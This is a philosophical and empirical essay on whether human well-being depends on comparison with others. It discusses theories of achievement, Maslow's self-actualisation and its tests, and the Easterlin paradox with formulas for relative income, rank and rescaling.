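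Swimming suits his argument because each swimmer has a separate lane. In tennis, the quality of a return depends partly on the serve, so nobody can judge one player's performance without looking at the other's. But this means that the opponent's skill adds value to the match, not that the opponent's defeat does. Both players can play superbly in a long final, and the loser's last mistake does not improve the winner's earlier shots.

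Morgan-Knapp adds that there is something incoherent about being proud of coming first, because the winner values both success at swimming and other people's failure at it. Cathy Mason disagrees, arguing that Tuggle could want the other girls to swim well and still want to swim faster than they do. She might even prefer strong opponents, since easy wins can feel empty. Her attitude becomes inconsistent only if she also cares about the others doing well for their own sake. Mason thinks it highly plausible that we should care about this. She therefore sees a promising ethical objection to valuing superiority, but no proof that pride in it is a factual mistake.

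She also suggests that being better than others could add to an achievement's value without being valuable on its own, as novelty can for a painting. The birth-date case makes this hard to believe about swimming, but it is easier to believe about art or science, where the first person to do something may give the world something new.

If Morgan-Knapp is right, a record-holder has achieved no more than anyone else who swims the same time, so people in a utopia miss nothing valuable by not holding a record. If Cathy Mason is right, winning may have some value that only the winner can have, but everyone else can still have the value of swimming fast. Neither view helps someone who badly wants to be first and who, on a desire theory, is worse off for failing. Morgan-Knapp accepts that wanting to win can make sense and can motivate people to do worthwhile things.

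### Would a fast swim still be excellent if everyone could do it?

Morgan-Knapp needs to be able to call a swim good without mentioning other swimmers. But in a passage he quotes from *Anthropocentric Constraints on Human Value* (2006), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson say that excelling at things contributes to flourishing, and that what counts as an excellent sprinter depends on how fast people are running at the time. In many fields, they add, comparison determines what is excellent as well as helping us to identify it. If so, a country where every ten-year-old swam 1:58.20 would have no excellent young swimmers, and its children would lack one thing that contributes to a flourishing life.

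But comparison can be evidence of how good something is without being part of what makes it good, as with a child's height. In Morgan-Knapp's example, a young violinist applies to a summer camp, and the jury tells her that she had the most nuanced phrasing of the hundreds of applicants they heard. She had taken her phrasing for granted, but now she pays attention to it and appreciates how good it is. She may be proud of the phrasing itself, without caring that it was better than the other applicants'. Her playing would have sounded the same even if the others had played better and the jury's praise had been less flattering.

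Protasi thinks comparison plays both roles. In support of the second, she cites surveys in which people said they would accept less intelligence or attractiveness, for themselves and their children, if it put them ahead of others. But many respondents seemed to see life as a competition in which anyone who is not ahead falls behind. This suggests they wanted intelligence partly for what it could get them, such as a good job. Their answers do not show that understanding something is worth less to a person when others understand it too. Protasi acknowledges that the dispute rests on conflicting intuitions about value.

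Morgan-Knapp answers D'Arms and Jacobson by arguing that pride does not require a threshold of excellence. Swimming is better the faster it is, and people are wiser the more they understand. How much pride is justified depends on how valuable the achievement is and how responsible the person is for it, and neither requires a comparison with other people. A time of 1:58.20 is just as fast however many people match it, even if "excellent" may be a comparative word.

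One consequence is that even a competent drive home from work justifies a tiny amount of pride. Morgan-Knapp accepts this and says only that it would be unwise to dwell on it. Isserow sees a similar problem in the psychologist William James's account of self-esteem, which divides a person's successes by their goals, so that someone whose only goal was to tie their shoelaces could get a perfect score.

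Treating speed itself as the thing of value has a further problem. Two hundred yards in 1:58.20 is about 5.6 kilometres an hour, so a parent could keep up with Tuggle by walking briskly along the side of the pool. The swim is impressive because swimming at that speed is hard, particularly for a ten-year-old, and not because the speed is impressive in itself. Difficulty would also explain why tying one's shoelaces is usually nothing to be proud of. But if difficulty is what makes a swim an achievement, comparisons with other people may matter after all, because a task can be hard for one person and easy for another.

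### Achievement as overcoming difficulty

In *The Value of Achievements*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2012) argues that difficulty, and not just the result, makes achievements valuable. Sukaina Hirji (2018) discusses one of Bradford's examples, climbing Everest, in *Not Always Worth the Effort*. Simply being at the top has little value, and a helicopter could take people there. The climb is worth more than the flight because overcoming difficulty exercises the will, which Bradford counts among the human capacities that are good to use for their own sake. She thinks achievement also requires competence, so someone who finds a cure for cancer by accident has not achieved anything in her sense, however many lives the cure saves.

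Bradford measures difficulty by how much effort the person makes, so it is relative to the person. Hasko von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that winning Olympic gold may then have been no greater an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile is for a child of eight or nine. He objects that Phelps has surely achieved more than any child. Bradford's view is still encouraging for a utopia, because everyone could achieve a great deal without making anyone else's effort less valuable.

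Greater ability would not by itself help people achieve things. If everyone could write like Goethe without trying, none of their books would be achievements for them, and they would have to attempt something harder. Ian Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, recounts Bradford's thought experiment about a utopia where people can get whatever they need at the touch of a button and cure boredom with a pill. Bradford thinks they would still look for challenges, and infers that difficulty is worth choosing for its own sake. Her prediction is a guess, and even if it is right, people might be choosing challenges out of habit.

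According to Dunkle, Bradford's account also relies on an average, since she counts an activity as difficult only if it takes sufficiently more intense effort than is average for that kind of activity. Everyone can still achieve something, although not every performance can be above average. Suppose ten runners each go for nine easy runs, at an effort of 2, and run one marathon, at an effort of 9. The average effort is 2.7, and all ten marathons are far above it.

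### If everyone were highly able

Experts often find hard things easy, which is a problem for measuring difficulty by the effort a person makes. On Bradford's view, a virtuoso who plays a very hard violin piece without strain achieves less than an amateur who struggles through it. Dunkle therefore measures difficulty by how much effort an average competitor would need. The virtuoso's performance is a great achievement because most violinists would have to work very hard to match it. Dunkle also considers a writer who injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, under his skin before writing an essay. The pain makes the work harder for him, but it does not make the essay a greater achievement, because other writers could produce the same essay without it.

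Dunkle holds that a person's well-being depends partly on how they compare with others, because achievements make a life go better and are valuable insofar as they surpass what others do. If everyone became as good as a virtuoso, the virtuoso's performance would no longer be much of an achievement.

Even so, achievement would not be strictly zero-sum. Dunkle counts people from the past as competitors, so a whole generation could outdo its predecessors, although its advantage would shrink as later generations reached the same level. People can also compete with their earlier selves. Dunkle imagines the sprinter Usain Bolt breaking his own 100-metre record so many times that everyone else gives up the event and he can be compared only with his own past performances.

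Von Kriegstein has proposed combining effort with a second kind of difficulty. As Hirji explains it, an activity is difficult in this sense if an adult of average ability would probably fail at it. The implications for a highly able society depend on which adults are used to set the average. Trotsky's future citizens would achieve a great deal by the standards of 1924, but much less by their own.

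Effort may still explain more than the virtuoso case suggests. Von Kriegstein (2017) argues in *Effort and Achievement* that when we admire effortless success, we are admiring ability rather than achievement. That seems right for a student who gets top marks without studying. It is less convincing for Helga, a painter in another of Dunkle's examples, who follows a pleasant daily routine and, with unusually little effort, produces a picture that starts a new artistic movement. It would be odd to say the picture was no achievement for her.

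But we can count Helga's painting as an achievement without comparing her with competitors. In a later paper, *Difficulty, effort, and ability* (2025), Dunkle favours measuring an action's difficulty by the level of ability needed to perform it reliably. Swimming 200 yards in 1:58.20 takes the same ability however many people have it, so by this measure the swim would be just as difficult if everyone could do it.

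Hirji offers another account, in which an achievement is something a person does competently that tests the limits of one of their capacities. These capacities may include creativity, reasoning and physical ability as well as the will. The virtuoso's easy performance of a very hard piece is an achievement because it shows how far the violinist has developed a musical skill. Everyone could have achievements of this kind, since they test a person's own limits.

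Hirji's view also gives a better account of what people lose through injustice. She adapts Virginia Woolf's story of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. William gets an education and writes masterpieces. Judith has to do housework and marry against her will, and manages only a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. Bradford's view implies that if Judith had to try harder than William, her achievement was in itself more valuable than his. Hirji agrees that Judith showed remarkable force of will, but says that she achieved less as a poet than she could have. A society that gave Judith time and an education might give her less to overcome, but it would let her write better poems.

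Developing a talent can therefore require resources that not everyone has. A poet needs time to write, and a skilled cellist needs a good instrument to show what she can do. On Hirji's view, a society might fail to provide enough time or good cellos, but teaching everyone else to play well would not make anyone's playing less of an achievement.

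## Maslow's community of self-actualising people

Everyone could have achievements that test their own limits. Being fully actualised is more demanding, because it means developing every capacity. The psychologist Abraham Maslow made the idea famous. In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), he wrote that "a musician must make music, an artist must paint, a poet must write" to be happy in the end. He called this need self-actualisation and defined it as the desire "to become everything that one is capable of becoming".

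Maslow put self-actualisation last in a hierarchy of five needs. Starving people think of little but food, and for them utopia is a place with plenty of it. Once they have eaten, they start to want safety, then love and belonging, then esteem, and finally self-actualisation. A need can emerge before the previous one is completely satisfied. Purely as an illustration, Maslow guessed that the average citizen had satisfied 85 per cent of their physiological needs, 70 per cent of their safety needs, 50 per cent of their need for love, 40 per cent for self-esteem and 10 per cent for self-actualisation.

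Comparison with others enters Maslow's hierarchy at the fourth level, esteem, which he divided into two desires. The first is for mastery, by which he meant strength, achievement, adequacy and confidence. The second is for reputation, which includes prestige, recognition, importance and appreciation. A boat-builder can get a sense of mastery from building a boat that floats, however others rank him. Prestige depends on rank, but appreciation need not, since a cook can appreciate the dishwasher without thinking less of the waiter.

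Self-actualisation involves no ranking, because it concerns only a person's own potential, but comparison could still hinder it indirectly. Maslow thought the need for self-actualisation emerges clearly only in people who have satisfied the other four needs. If esteem, the fourth need, were zero-sum, some people would never get past it. But he allowed for exceptions, such as creative people who keep creating although their other needs are unmet. In a later study, *Self-Actualizing People*, he added that people can become independent of others' good opinion. One of his subjects accepted an honour he privately despised, because refusing it would have hurt the people offering it. The best way Maslow knew to gain this independence was to have had plenty of love and respect in the past. If early respect has this effect, a utopia would have to give it to every child, which parents can do without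 ranking their children.

### How Maslow chose his examples

Maslow started with the everyday idea of a psychologically healthy person. He picked people who seemed to fit it, studied them, revised the definition and used the new one to pick again. Candidates had to show no sign of neurosis or other mental illness, and they had to be making full use of their talents. No living person satisfied the everyday idea, so Maslow stopped rejecting people for single faults. When he told candidates what he was studying, some froze, some laughed and some broke off contact. After that he studied people indirectly, and almost in secret.

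Maslow was fairly sure of only five self-actualising people: three of his contemporaries, Thomas Jefferson, and Abraham Lincoln in his last years. He considered Einstein, Eleanor Roosevelt and Spinoza highly probable cases, and thought Beethoven and Freud probably or certainly fell short. He listed Goethe, one of the three people Trotsky used to describe the average person of the future, only alongside sixteen younger people who seemed to be developing in the right direction. So even if the average person reached Goethe's level, as Trotsky forecast, Maslow might have called few people self-actualising.

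*Self-Actualization Myths* (Compton, 2018), a sympathetic review of the theory, reports that Maslow screened 3,000 students and found only one he could use immediately as a subject, plus one or two dozen who might be suitable later. He concluded that young people in his society perhaps could not self-actualise in the way his older subjects had. He estimated that less than 1 per cent of adults were self-actualising.

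Maslow apologised to readers who expected conventional sampling, but a worse problem is that his method is partly circular. He chose people he admired, so the traits they share partly reflect what he admired. For example, he classed jealousy and envy as remnants of psychological ill health and screened his subjects for health, so he could not present their freedom from envy as a discovery. Compton replies that no theory of well-being can avoid value judgements, and that people in many societies admire Maslow's subjects too. This is a fair defence of Maslow's ideal, but it does not make his portrait of such people better evidence.

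Maslow did not fully explain why self-actualising people are so rare. According to Tillier's *Maslow's Ideas*, a collection of Maslow's statements, he believed that every baby is in principle capable of self-actualisation, which suggests that bad conditions prevent most people from achieving it. But in *Self-Actualizing People* he left open whether people also need some minimum of talent.

Maslow came back to the question in a book on management, where he described an experiment on chickens. When researchers fed inferior chickens the diet that superior chickens had chosen, the inferior ones put on weight, laid better eggs and rose in the pecking order. But they got only about halfway to the superior birds' level.

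If every chicken had eaten the better diet, all could have grown heavier, but not all could have risen in the pecking order. A chicken that gets only halfway to a better chicken's weight may still have reached its own limit. The experiment therefore suggests that good conditions would not make everyone equal, but this does not settle whether they would let everyone develop fully.

### Eupsychia and the complaints that never end

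Maslow called his imagined good society Eupsychia. He first pictured a thousand healthy families settling in an empty land, and later defined Eupsychia as the culture that a thousand self-actualising people would create on a sheltered island if nobody interfered with them. He expected the islanders to give one another a lot of freedom and to use little force, but he was less sure about their economy.

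This thought experiment starts with people who are already self-actualising. If fewer than 1 in 100 adults are, the founders would have to search more than 100,000 adults to find a thousand of them. Eupsychia can help us think about how such people would live together, but not about whether a society could make everyone self-actualising. The islanders' children would be a harder test, because nobody would have selected them.

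Maslow was hopeful about people like these children. Sosteric (2026) quotes him as saying that people under good conditions can be expected to show affection, altruism, honesty and trust, and that satisfying basic needs is the main path to self-actualisation. But he came to think that satisfying those needs might not be enough. In a passage Compton quotes, he says that the motives of self-actualising people do not appear automatically once a person's basic needs are met. Some members of a society could therefore have food, safety, love and respect and still have no wish to develop their talents.

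The islanders would also need a cause to work for. Kaufman (2022), in an extract from a book that updates Maslow's theory, quotes Maslow as saying that self-actualising people are, "without one single exception", devoted to a cause outside themselves. Maslow's examples included Harriet Tubman and Frederick Douglass, who fought slavery, and Jane Addams, who worked among the urban poor. A finished utopia would have no slavery or poverty, so people like them would have to find other causes.

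Maslow thought they would have no trouble finding some, because people never run out of things to complain about. He set out this "grumble theory" for managers in *On Low Grumbles, High Grumbles, and Metagrumbles*, a chapter of the same O'Reilly book. In this theory, the level of complaints in a workplace measures the organisation's health. Low grumbles are about things like cold, danger and bad food. High grumbles are about dignity, or who gets credit for work. Metagrumbles are about shortcomings in the world at large, such as injustice, untruth or ugliness. Maslow's favourite example was a committee complaining that the rose gardens in the local parks were not well enough cared for. He thought this was a wonderful sign of how well the committee's members must be living. Under his theory, when managers improve conditions, complaints move to a higher level but don't stop.

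If Maslow was right, people in any utopia will always want something more. That is a problem for anyone who defines utopia as complete satisfaction, but it also weakens the argument from stagnation. People who are unhappy with the rose gardens have a reason to improve them, and nobody has to lose for that to happen, so discontent could drive progress without rivalry. Whether it would is less clear, since people may complain about a garden without doing the work to improve it. Maslow also proposed the theory as a general principle, without measuring complaints before and after conditions improved.

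High grumbles may also be harder to resolve than low ones. A manager can heat a cold workshop for everyone at once, but cannot satisfy two engineers who each want the main credit for the same invention.

A community of self-actualising people would not necessarily be very happy. Maslow did not list greater happiness among their characteristics. According to Compton, he even had the impression that those who had mystical or "peak" experiences were less happy than those who did not, because humanity's failures made them sad.

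### How the hierarchy has fared in tests

Maslow's theory makes two testable predictions, that people meet their needs in roughly the order he gave and that satisfying one need makes the next more important to them.

The best-known review, by Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell in 1976, covered ten studies that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together, and three in which people ranked their needs. It found only partial support for the order. Studies that followed people over time did not support the second claim. A later group led by Frank Wicker argued that the earlier tests had been poorly designed. According to Compton, the group's own data fitted the theory better, and Wicker and his colleagues concluded that it was too soon to call the theory refuted.

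Comparisons between countries have given Maslow more support. Michael Hagerty (1999) studied 88 countries from 1960 to 1994 and found that they tended to make progress on needs in about the order Maslow predicted. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, similarly reports that self-actualisation is more common in populations where more people have met their basic needs. But countries that feed their people well usually also have better schools and more leisure, so these comparisons cannot show that being well fed frees people to develop their talents.

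In the most informative test, Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) analysed opinion survey answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. The questions covered whether people had enough money for food and shelter, felt safe, had someone to rely on, felt respected, could learn and do what they did best, and could choose how to spend their time. People tended to meet their basic and safety needs first, but meeting any one need was associated with higher well-being, largely regardless of whether they had met the others. People who were short of food, for example, still seemed to benefit from having friends and using a skill.

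Tay and Diener also found that people rated their lives higher in countries where more of their compatriots had met their needs, even after allowing for how well they had met their own. If well-being were purely relative, we would expect the opposite. The finding is a correlation that something else about those countries may explain, but it gives no sign that one person's fulfilment comes at the expense of another's.

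The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships all at once, not in a hierarchy. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) tested this against Maslow's view by surveying several hundred adults who had reason to feel unsafe, some because of crime in South Africa and others because of poverty in China. The three needs were related to well-being whether or not people felt safe. If Maslow's order were strict, they should have mattered less to the people who felt least safe.

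Research on self-actualisation has largely moved from the order of needs to the traits of people who score highly on measures of it. Scientific American's *What Does It Mean to Be Self-Actualized in the 21st Century?* says that a strict hierarchy was never really Maslow's focus, and that he never drew the famous pyramid. Kaufman has built a 30-item questionnaire covering ten of the traits Maslow described, and people who score higher on it also report greater life satisfaction and more creativity. Compton lists many similar correlations from older questionnaires, including links to higher self-esteem and lower anxiety.

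These results are weaker than they look. The questionnaires ask about things like self-acceptance, so part of their correlation with self-esteem comes from overlapping questions. Many participants were students, and Maslow found only one usable subject among 3,000 students. According to an Illinois State University page on Maslow, the theory has gathered very limited support in over 70 years. Compton, who counts 1,112 quantitative studies, is more favourable, but many of those studies concern the traits of self-actualising people rather than the hierarchy of needs.

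Human needs do not follow a strict hierarchy, which is good news for a utopia. If people can develop their talents without first securing esteem, losing out on status need not stop them.

### Why nobody can develop every capacity

Full actualisation also faces obstacles unrelated to comparison, the simplest of which is time. In *The German Ideology*, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels imagined a communist society in which the same person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner. In *Self-Realization in Work and Politics* (1986), the social theorist Jon Elster took Marx's ideal to be that people should fully and freely develop their abilities and use them where others can see the results.

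Marx's ideal was that people would develop their abilities freely and fully. Elster drops "fully", but thinks the freedom to choose which abilities to develop is worth defending. Someone with twenty talents that each take five years to develop can develop at most ten in a fifty-year working life. Living twice as long would help less than it seems to, because skills fade without practice and some exclude each other. Nobody can have the body of a champion weightlifter and that of a champion marathon runner at the same time. People who try to develop every talent also tend to remain amateurs at all of them, and never get the satisfaction of doing something really well.

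Maslow's definition has the same problem, since "everything that one is capable of becoming" includes lives that one person could not combine. He seems to have treated complete actualisation as a limit. Tillier records his view that people approach the highest values but practically never attain them.

Elster also requires that others can see the results, because he argues that self-esteem comes largely from the esteem of others, who need something to esteem. But an audience takes up other people's time. Suppose that everyone in a society writes one story a year, which takes an hour to read. If each author wants 100 readers, the average person must read for 100 hours a year, or about two hours a week. If each wants 10,000 readers, the average person must read for 10,000 hours a year, more than the 8,760 hours a year contains, so not everyone can have an audience that large.

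### Conductors, and people who need victims

Some capacities can be used only in a role that only a few people can hold at once. An orchestra of eighty players needs one conductor. If all eighty could conduct well, seventy-nine of them would not be using that capacity at any given concert, even if nobody cared who was best. They could take turns, but with eighty concerts a year each would conduct once, which is probably too rarely to become very good at it. They could split into eight groups of ten, each with its own conductor, but the groups would be too small to be symphony orchestras.

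The philosopher John Rawls suggested how people might share in abilities they never develop. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes a group of musicians who could each have learned to play any instrument in the orchestra equally well. By a kind of tacit agreement, each perfects one instrument, and they realise the powers of all of them by performing together. Rawls calls this kind of association a social union. Its members share aims and enjoy one another's developed talents, so the oboist's skill enriches the violinist's life. He thought a whole society could be a social union made up of many smaller ones.

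A social union does a lot for well-being because its members enjoy each other's excellence, whereas other people's excellence only made Nozick's mathematician feel inferior. But it does not make anyone fully actualised, since a violinist who loves the oboist's playing still cannot play the oboe. Rawls's example also assumes that the musicians are equally talented and content with their instruments. A violinist who auditioned for conductor and lost may enjoy the winner's concerts less. Rawls thought that people who are secure in the use of their own powers tend to appreciate what others do well. If so, a social union works best when every member has something they do well.

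Other capacities can be developed fully only by harming someone else. An essayist in The New Atlantis objects that Maslow's ideal of becoming everything one can be allows for moral ugliness. A man with a gift for fraud could realise his potential by becoming a better swindler. Maslow could answer that such a man is not psychologically healthy and so is not self-actualising. But that answer makes psychological health the test of which capacities people should develop, so the ideal is no longer to develop all of them.

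Other talents, such as a trauma surgeon's, don't cause suffering but can be used only when someone suffers. A society that prevented almost all accidents would leave some gifted surgeons with little to do, and it would be absurd to keep the roads dangerous for their sake. Many such people could turn to something related. Steady hands and a cool head are also useful for restoring paintings, and a potential swindler might make a good stage magician. But the new work may not use all the abilities that the original work would have.

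A more modest ideal survives these objections, in which each person chooses a set of capacities that fits into one life and does not require wronging anyone, and develops them to a high level. A society could fall well short of full actualisation and still achieve this for everyone if it offered enough teaching, time and useful roles. The difficulty depends on whether "a high level" means close to a person's own limit or a fixed standard. Everyone can get close to their own limit, but some people will never be able to play a violin concerto, however good their teachers are, and would need to find another activity in which they can reach the fixed standard.

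## Rising national income and reported happiness

Teaching, free time and useful roles for everyone cost money, and most societies expect economic growth to pay for them. Growth is also a good test of whether well-being is relative, because it raises most people's incomes together. If people cared only about being richer than others, doubling everyone's income would make no one happier.

The economist Richard Easterlin was the first to check this against surveys, in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). He used thirty surveys conducted in nineteen countries between 1946 and 1970. Some asked people whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. Others used the psychologist Hadley Cantril's ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

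Within each country, richer people were happier. In the United States in December 1970, 56 per cent of people with incomes of $15,000 or more said they were very happy, compared with 29 per cent of those with incomes under $3,000. The highest-status group was happier than the lowest in every survey, and scored an average of 1.8 points higher on the ladder.

Life ratings differed less between countries than the gaps within countries would suggest. Income per head in West Germany was about fourteen times that in Nigeria, but West Germans rated their lives only half a point higher, at 5.3 against 4.8. Within Brazil, the top group's rating was 3.4 points above the bottom group's.

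The American figures also showed no lasting rise. The share of people who said they were very happy rose from 39 per cent in 1946 to 53 per cent in 1957, then fell to 43 per cent in 1970. The Easterlin paradox, as this pattern became known, is that richer people are happier at any one time, but long-run growth does not bring a matching rise in happiness.

Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare what they can afford with a national norm, which rises as the country gets richer. In Cantril's interviews, an Indian farm labourer who earned about $10 a month hoped for a piece of land, a house and a cow, while an American hoped for a new car and a boat. Easterlin also considered whether pollution and congestion, rather than comparison, might be cancelling out the benefits of growth. He thought this less likely, because people who talked about their own happiness mostly mentioned money,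 family and health.

### Is the trend really flat?

The best-known challenge came from *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. Using data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied, and they found no income beyond which the benefit stopped. They also found that happiness tended to rise as economies grew. They concluded that absolute income clearly matters to happiness, and that comparison with others' incomes matters less.

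Easterlin came to accept that richer countries are happier, so the dispute is now about trends over time. He objected that many studies that find a link between these trends cover too few years. In a recession, incomes and happiness fall together, and both recover afterwards. A short series can therefore show a strong link even if happiness is no higher after fifty years of growth. His critics answer that some long series are unreliable. In Japan, for example, pollsters changed the question several times, and happiness rose with income during the periods when the wording stayed the same.

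The United States has a similar problem. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, 2026) combines ladder scores from 1959 to 2008. The average rose from 6.58 to 7.28, but the increases came when the data switched from one survey series to another. Within each series there was no clear trend, although income per head almost tripled over the period.

Prati and Senik describe life satisfaction, people's rating of their lives as a whole, as flat in most of the developed world and in some fast-growing economies such as India and Bangladesh, but not in China or Central and Eastern Europe. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, lists China among the flat cases, so researchers still disagree about whether life satisfaction stayed flat during China's economic boom, one of the largest in history.

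The paradox can hold even if average happiness rises over time. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, average well-being has risen in recent decades, but no faster in countries whose economies grew faster. That would count against growth as a route to happiness. It would also count against the claim that well-being is wholly relative, because if it were, the average could not have risen.

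### A formula for relative income

A simple formula shows how much of the paradox comparison could explain:

*u* = *a* · ln(own income) + *b* · ln(own income / average income)

Here *u* is a person's well-being, *a* is the weight of absolute income and *b* is the weight of comparison. The natural logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage changes count equally, so a rise from £10,000 to £20,000 adds as much as a rise from £20,000 to £40,000.

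Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8. If one person in a large country doubles their income, the average hardly changes, so both terms rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. The person's well-being rises by 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.69. If everyone's income doubles, each person's ratio to the average stays the same, so only the first term rises and each person's well-being increases by 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14. Doubling everyone's income therefore raises each person's well-being a fifth as much as doubling that person's income alone. It would have no effect only if *a* were zero.

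This is roughly the pattern that Easterlin found. A survey at a single date compares people who face the same national average, so it reflects both weights. A trend over time reflects only *a*, which may be too small to notice. If one unit of *u* were one point on the ladder, 25 years of growth at 2 per cent a year would raise the average score by 0.1. Most of the American surveys that Prati and Senik used have a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.1 between two of them could easily be due to chance.

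Even in a utopia, people's comparison terms cannot add up to more than zero. If two people have incomes of £10,000 and £30,000, the average is £20,000, and their comparison terms are ln 0.5 = −0.693 and ln 1.5 = 0.405, which add up to −0.288. If both had £20,000, each term would be ln 1 = 0, and the total would be zero. The same limit holds for any number of people, because falling below the average by some amount lowers the logarithm more than rising above it by the same amount raises it.

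With this formula, comparison is not zero-sum. Moving the two people to £20,000 each adds 0.29 to their combined well-being, counting both terms. Growth alone would add as much only if both incomes slightly more than doubled. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people would work less if incomes were equalised, which would shrink the total.

Growth that makes incomes less equal can have the opposite effect. Suppose two people start with £20,000 each, and one rises to £60,000 while the other stays at £20,000. Average income doubles, but the gain from the absolute term averages 0.11 per person and the loss from the comparison term averages slightly more. Average well-being would be roughly flat even though absolute income matters.

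These results depend on the logarithm. If people cared about the plain ratio of their income to the average, as in the simplest version of Easterlin's explanation, the ratios would always average 1, and neither growth nor equality could change total happiness.

### Rank instead of distance

Comparison is also zero-sum if people care about how many others they outrank. Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (2010), tested this idea on British data. They measured a person's rank as

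*R* = (*i* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of people in the reference group and *i* − 1 is the number who earn less. In a group of five people with different incomes, the ranks are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if all five incomes double or if the richest person's income increases a hundredfold.

| What well-being depends on | Everyone's income doubles | Everyone gets the same share of the same total |
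|---|---|---|
| The formula above, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 | The average rises by 0.14 | The average rises |
| Income divided by average income | The average stays at 1 | The average stays at 1 |
| Rank | The average stays at 0.5 | The average stays at 0.5, if people who tie share the middle rank |

The study used 86,679 answers that British adults gave to a question about life satisfaction between 1997 and 2004. Taken separately, rank and the logarithm of income both predicted satisfaction. When Boyce and colleagues put both into the same analysis, only rank still predicted it. The highest earner was about 0.3 standard deviations more satisfied than the lowest. The result was similar when they ranked people only against others of the same region, the same age, or the same sex and level of education.

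They also found that people gave about 1.75 times as much weight to those who earned more than they did as to those who earned less. With that weighting, the middle person in a group of five has a rank of 0.36 instead of 0.5, and the group's average rank falls to 0.43. Comparison then makes people less satisfied on the whole, and growth still cannot change the average rank.

Boyce and colleagues concluded that pursuing growth might not make people any happier, because the amount of rank in a society is fixed. Their data give only limited support for this. In any one year, rank and income both describe the same list of incomes. The model with rank explained 8.38 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and the model with income explained 8.26 per cent. This small difference may only mean that rank fits the curve between income and satisfaction slightly better than a logarithm does.

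The analyses by region and age are more convincing, because two people with the same income can have different ranks in their own groups. But no analysis of one country over seven years can show what would happen if everyone became twice as rich. When Boyce and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the effect of rank was much smaller, at 0.06 instead of 0.30. Much of the difference between high and low earners may therefore come from other lasting differences between them, such as health or temperament.

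The rank model also has trouble explaining differences between countries. Average rank is the same in every country, so if income affected satisfaction only through a person's rank within their country, higher national income would not raise average satisfaction. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the link between income and satisfaction is about as strong between countries as within them. A defender of the rank model could reply that people also compare themselves with foreigners, or that rich countries have other advantages, such as better government.

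Boyce and colleagues acknowledged another possibility that was difficult to rule out, that rank affects how people rate their happiness but not how happy they are. Someone who earns more than most people may assume they are also happier than most, and so choose a higher number.

### Getting used to wealth, or marking more strictly

The same doubt applies to trends in reported happiness. Two explanations fit a flat trend equally well, but one implies that growth has improved people's lives and the other implies that it hasn't.

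The first is adaptation, also called the hedonic treadmill. A family that buys its first washing machine is delighted for a few months, then takes it for granted, wants something else, and feels no better than before. Adaptation would make lasting improvement difficult, but it would not make well-being zero-sum, because people get used to what they have regardless of what others have.

The second is rescaling, a change in what people mean by a given score. The family goes on feeling better, but its idea of the best possible life has improved too, so it gives the same score as before. Similarly, a teacher who marks more strictly as the class's essays improve may award the same average grade every year.

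Prati and Senik describe rescaling with a short equation:

reported score = (actual satisfaction − *k*) / *d*

If the whole scale moves up by *k* points, people need more satisfaction to reach each score. With a shift of 2, someone whose satisfaction was 8 on the old scale now reports 6. If the scale stretches, so that the bottom still represents the same life but the top represents a better one, *d* increases. With a stretch of 1.1, the same person reports about 7.3.

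Other people can affect how someone rescales their answers without affecting that person's well-being. People learn what the best possible life looks like partly by watching others, so a neighbour's new house might lead someone to lower their score from 8 to 7 without making them any less happy.

### What people remember about their happiness

To look for rescaling, Prati and Senik used a question that American pollsters had asked for decades, about where people had stood on the ladder five years earlier. In 1964, Americans rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives in 1959 at 5.92, but those surveyed in 1959 had rated their lives at 6.58. People repeatedly rated the past lower than respondents had rated it at the time. On average, they said their lives had improved by about 0.74 points in five years, although their ratings of the present hardly rose from one survey to the next.

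If people remember their past satisfaction correctly but report it on today's scale, the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 measures how far the scale has moved. Prati and Senik added up these changes from 1959 to 2008, after a small correction for memory errors. The average American's satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and rose to about two and a half times its 1959 level if the scale only stretched. With stretching alone, the 2008 average would have been 17.2 on the 1959 scale.

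The correction can also make the present look worse, and it would be suspicious if it never did. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when pollsters asked them in 2023 about their lives five years earlier, their answers implied that satisfaction had fallen by nearly two points on the old scale. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by reported scores, despite the lockdowns, but the corrected figures show a fall. It is more plausible that war and lockdown lowered the standards by which people judged their lives than that they did no harm.

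Some people also notice their standards changing. In an American survey, 42 per cent said that their idea of the best possible life had risen over the previous five years, and 20 per cent said it had fallen. About 30 per cent saw no change at either end of the scale.

The main objection is that people may misremember. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik themselves treated gaps of this kind as a memory bias. They found that happy people remember more improvement than there was, and unhappy people more decline. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that only about half the respondents in one of the datasets correctly recalled how their satisfaction compared with their answer a year before. Easterlin proposed that instead of recalling their past feelings, people think of their lower past income and imagine how they would feel about it now.

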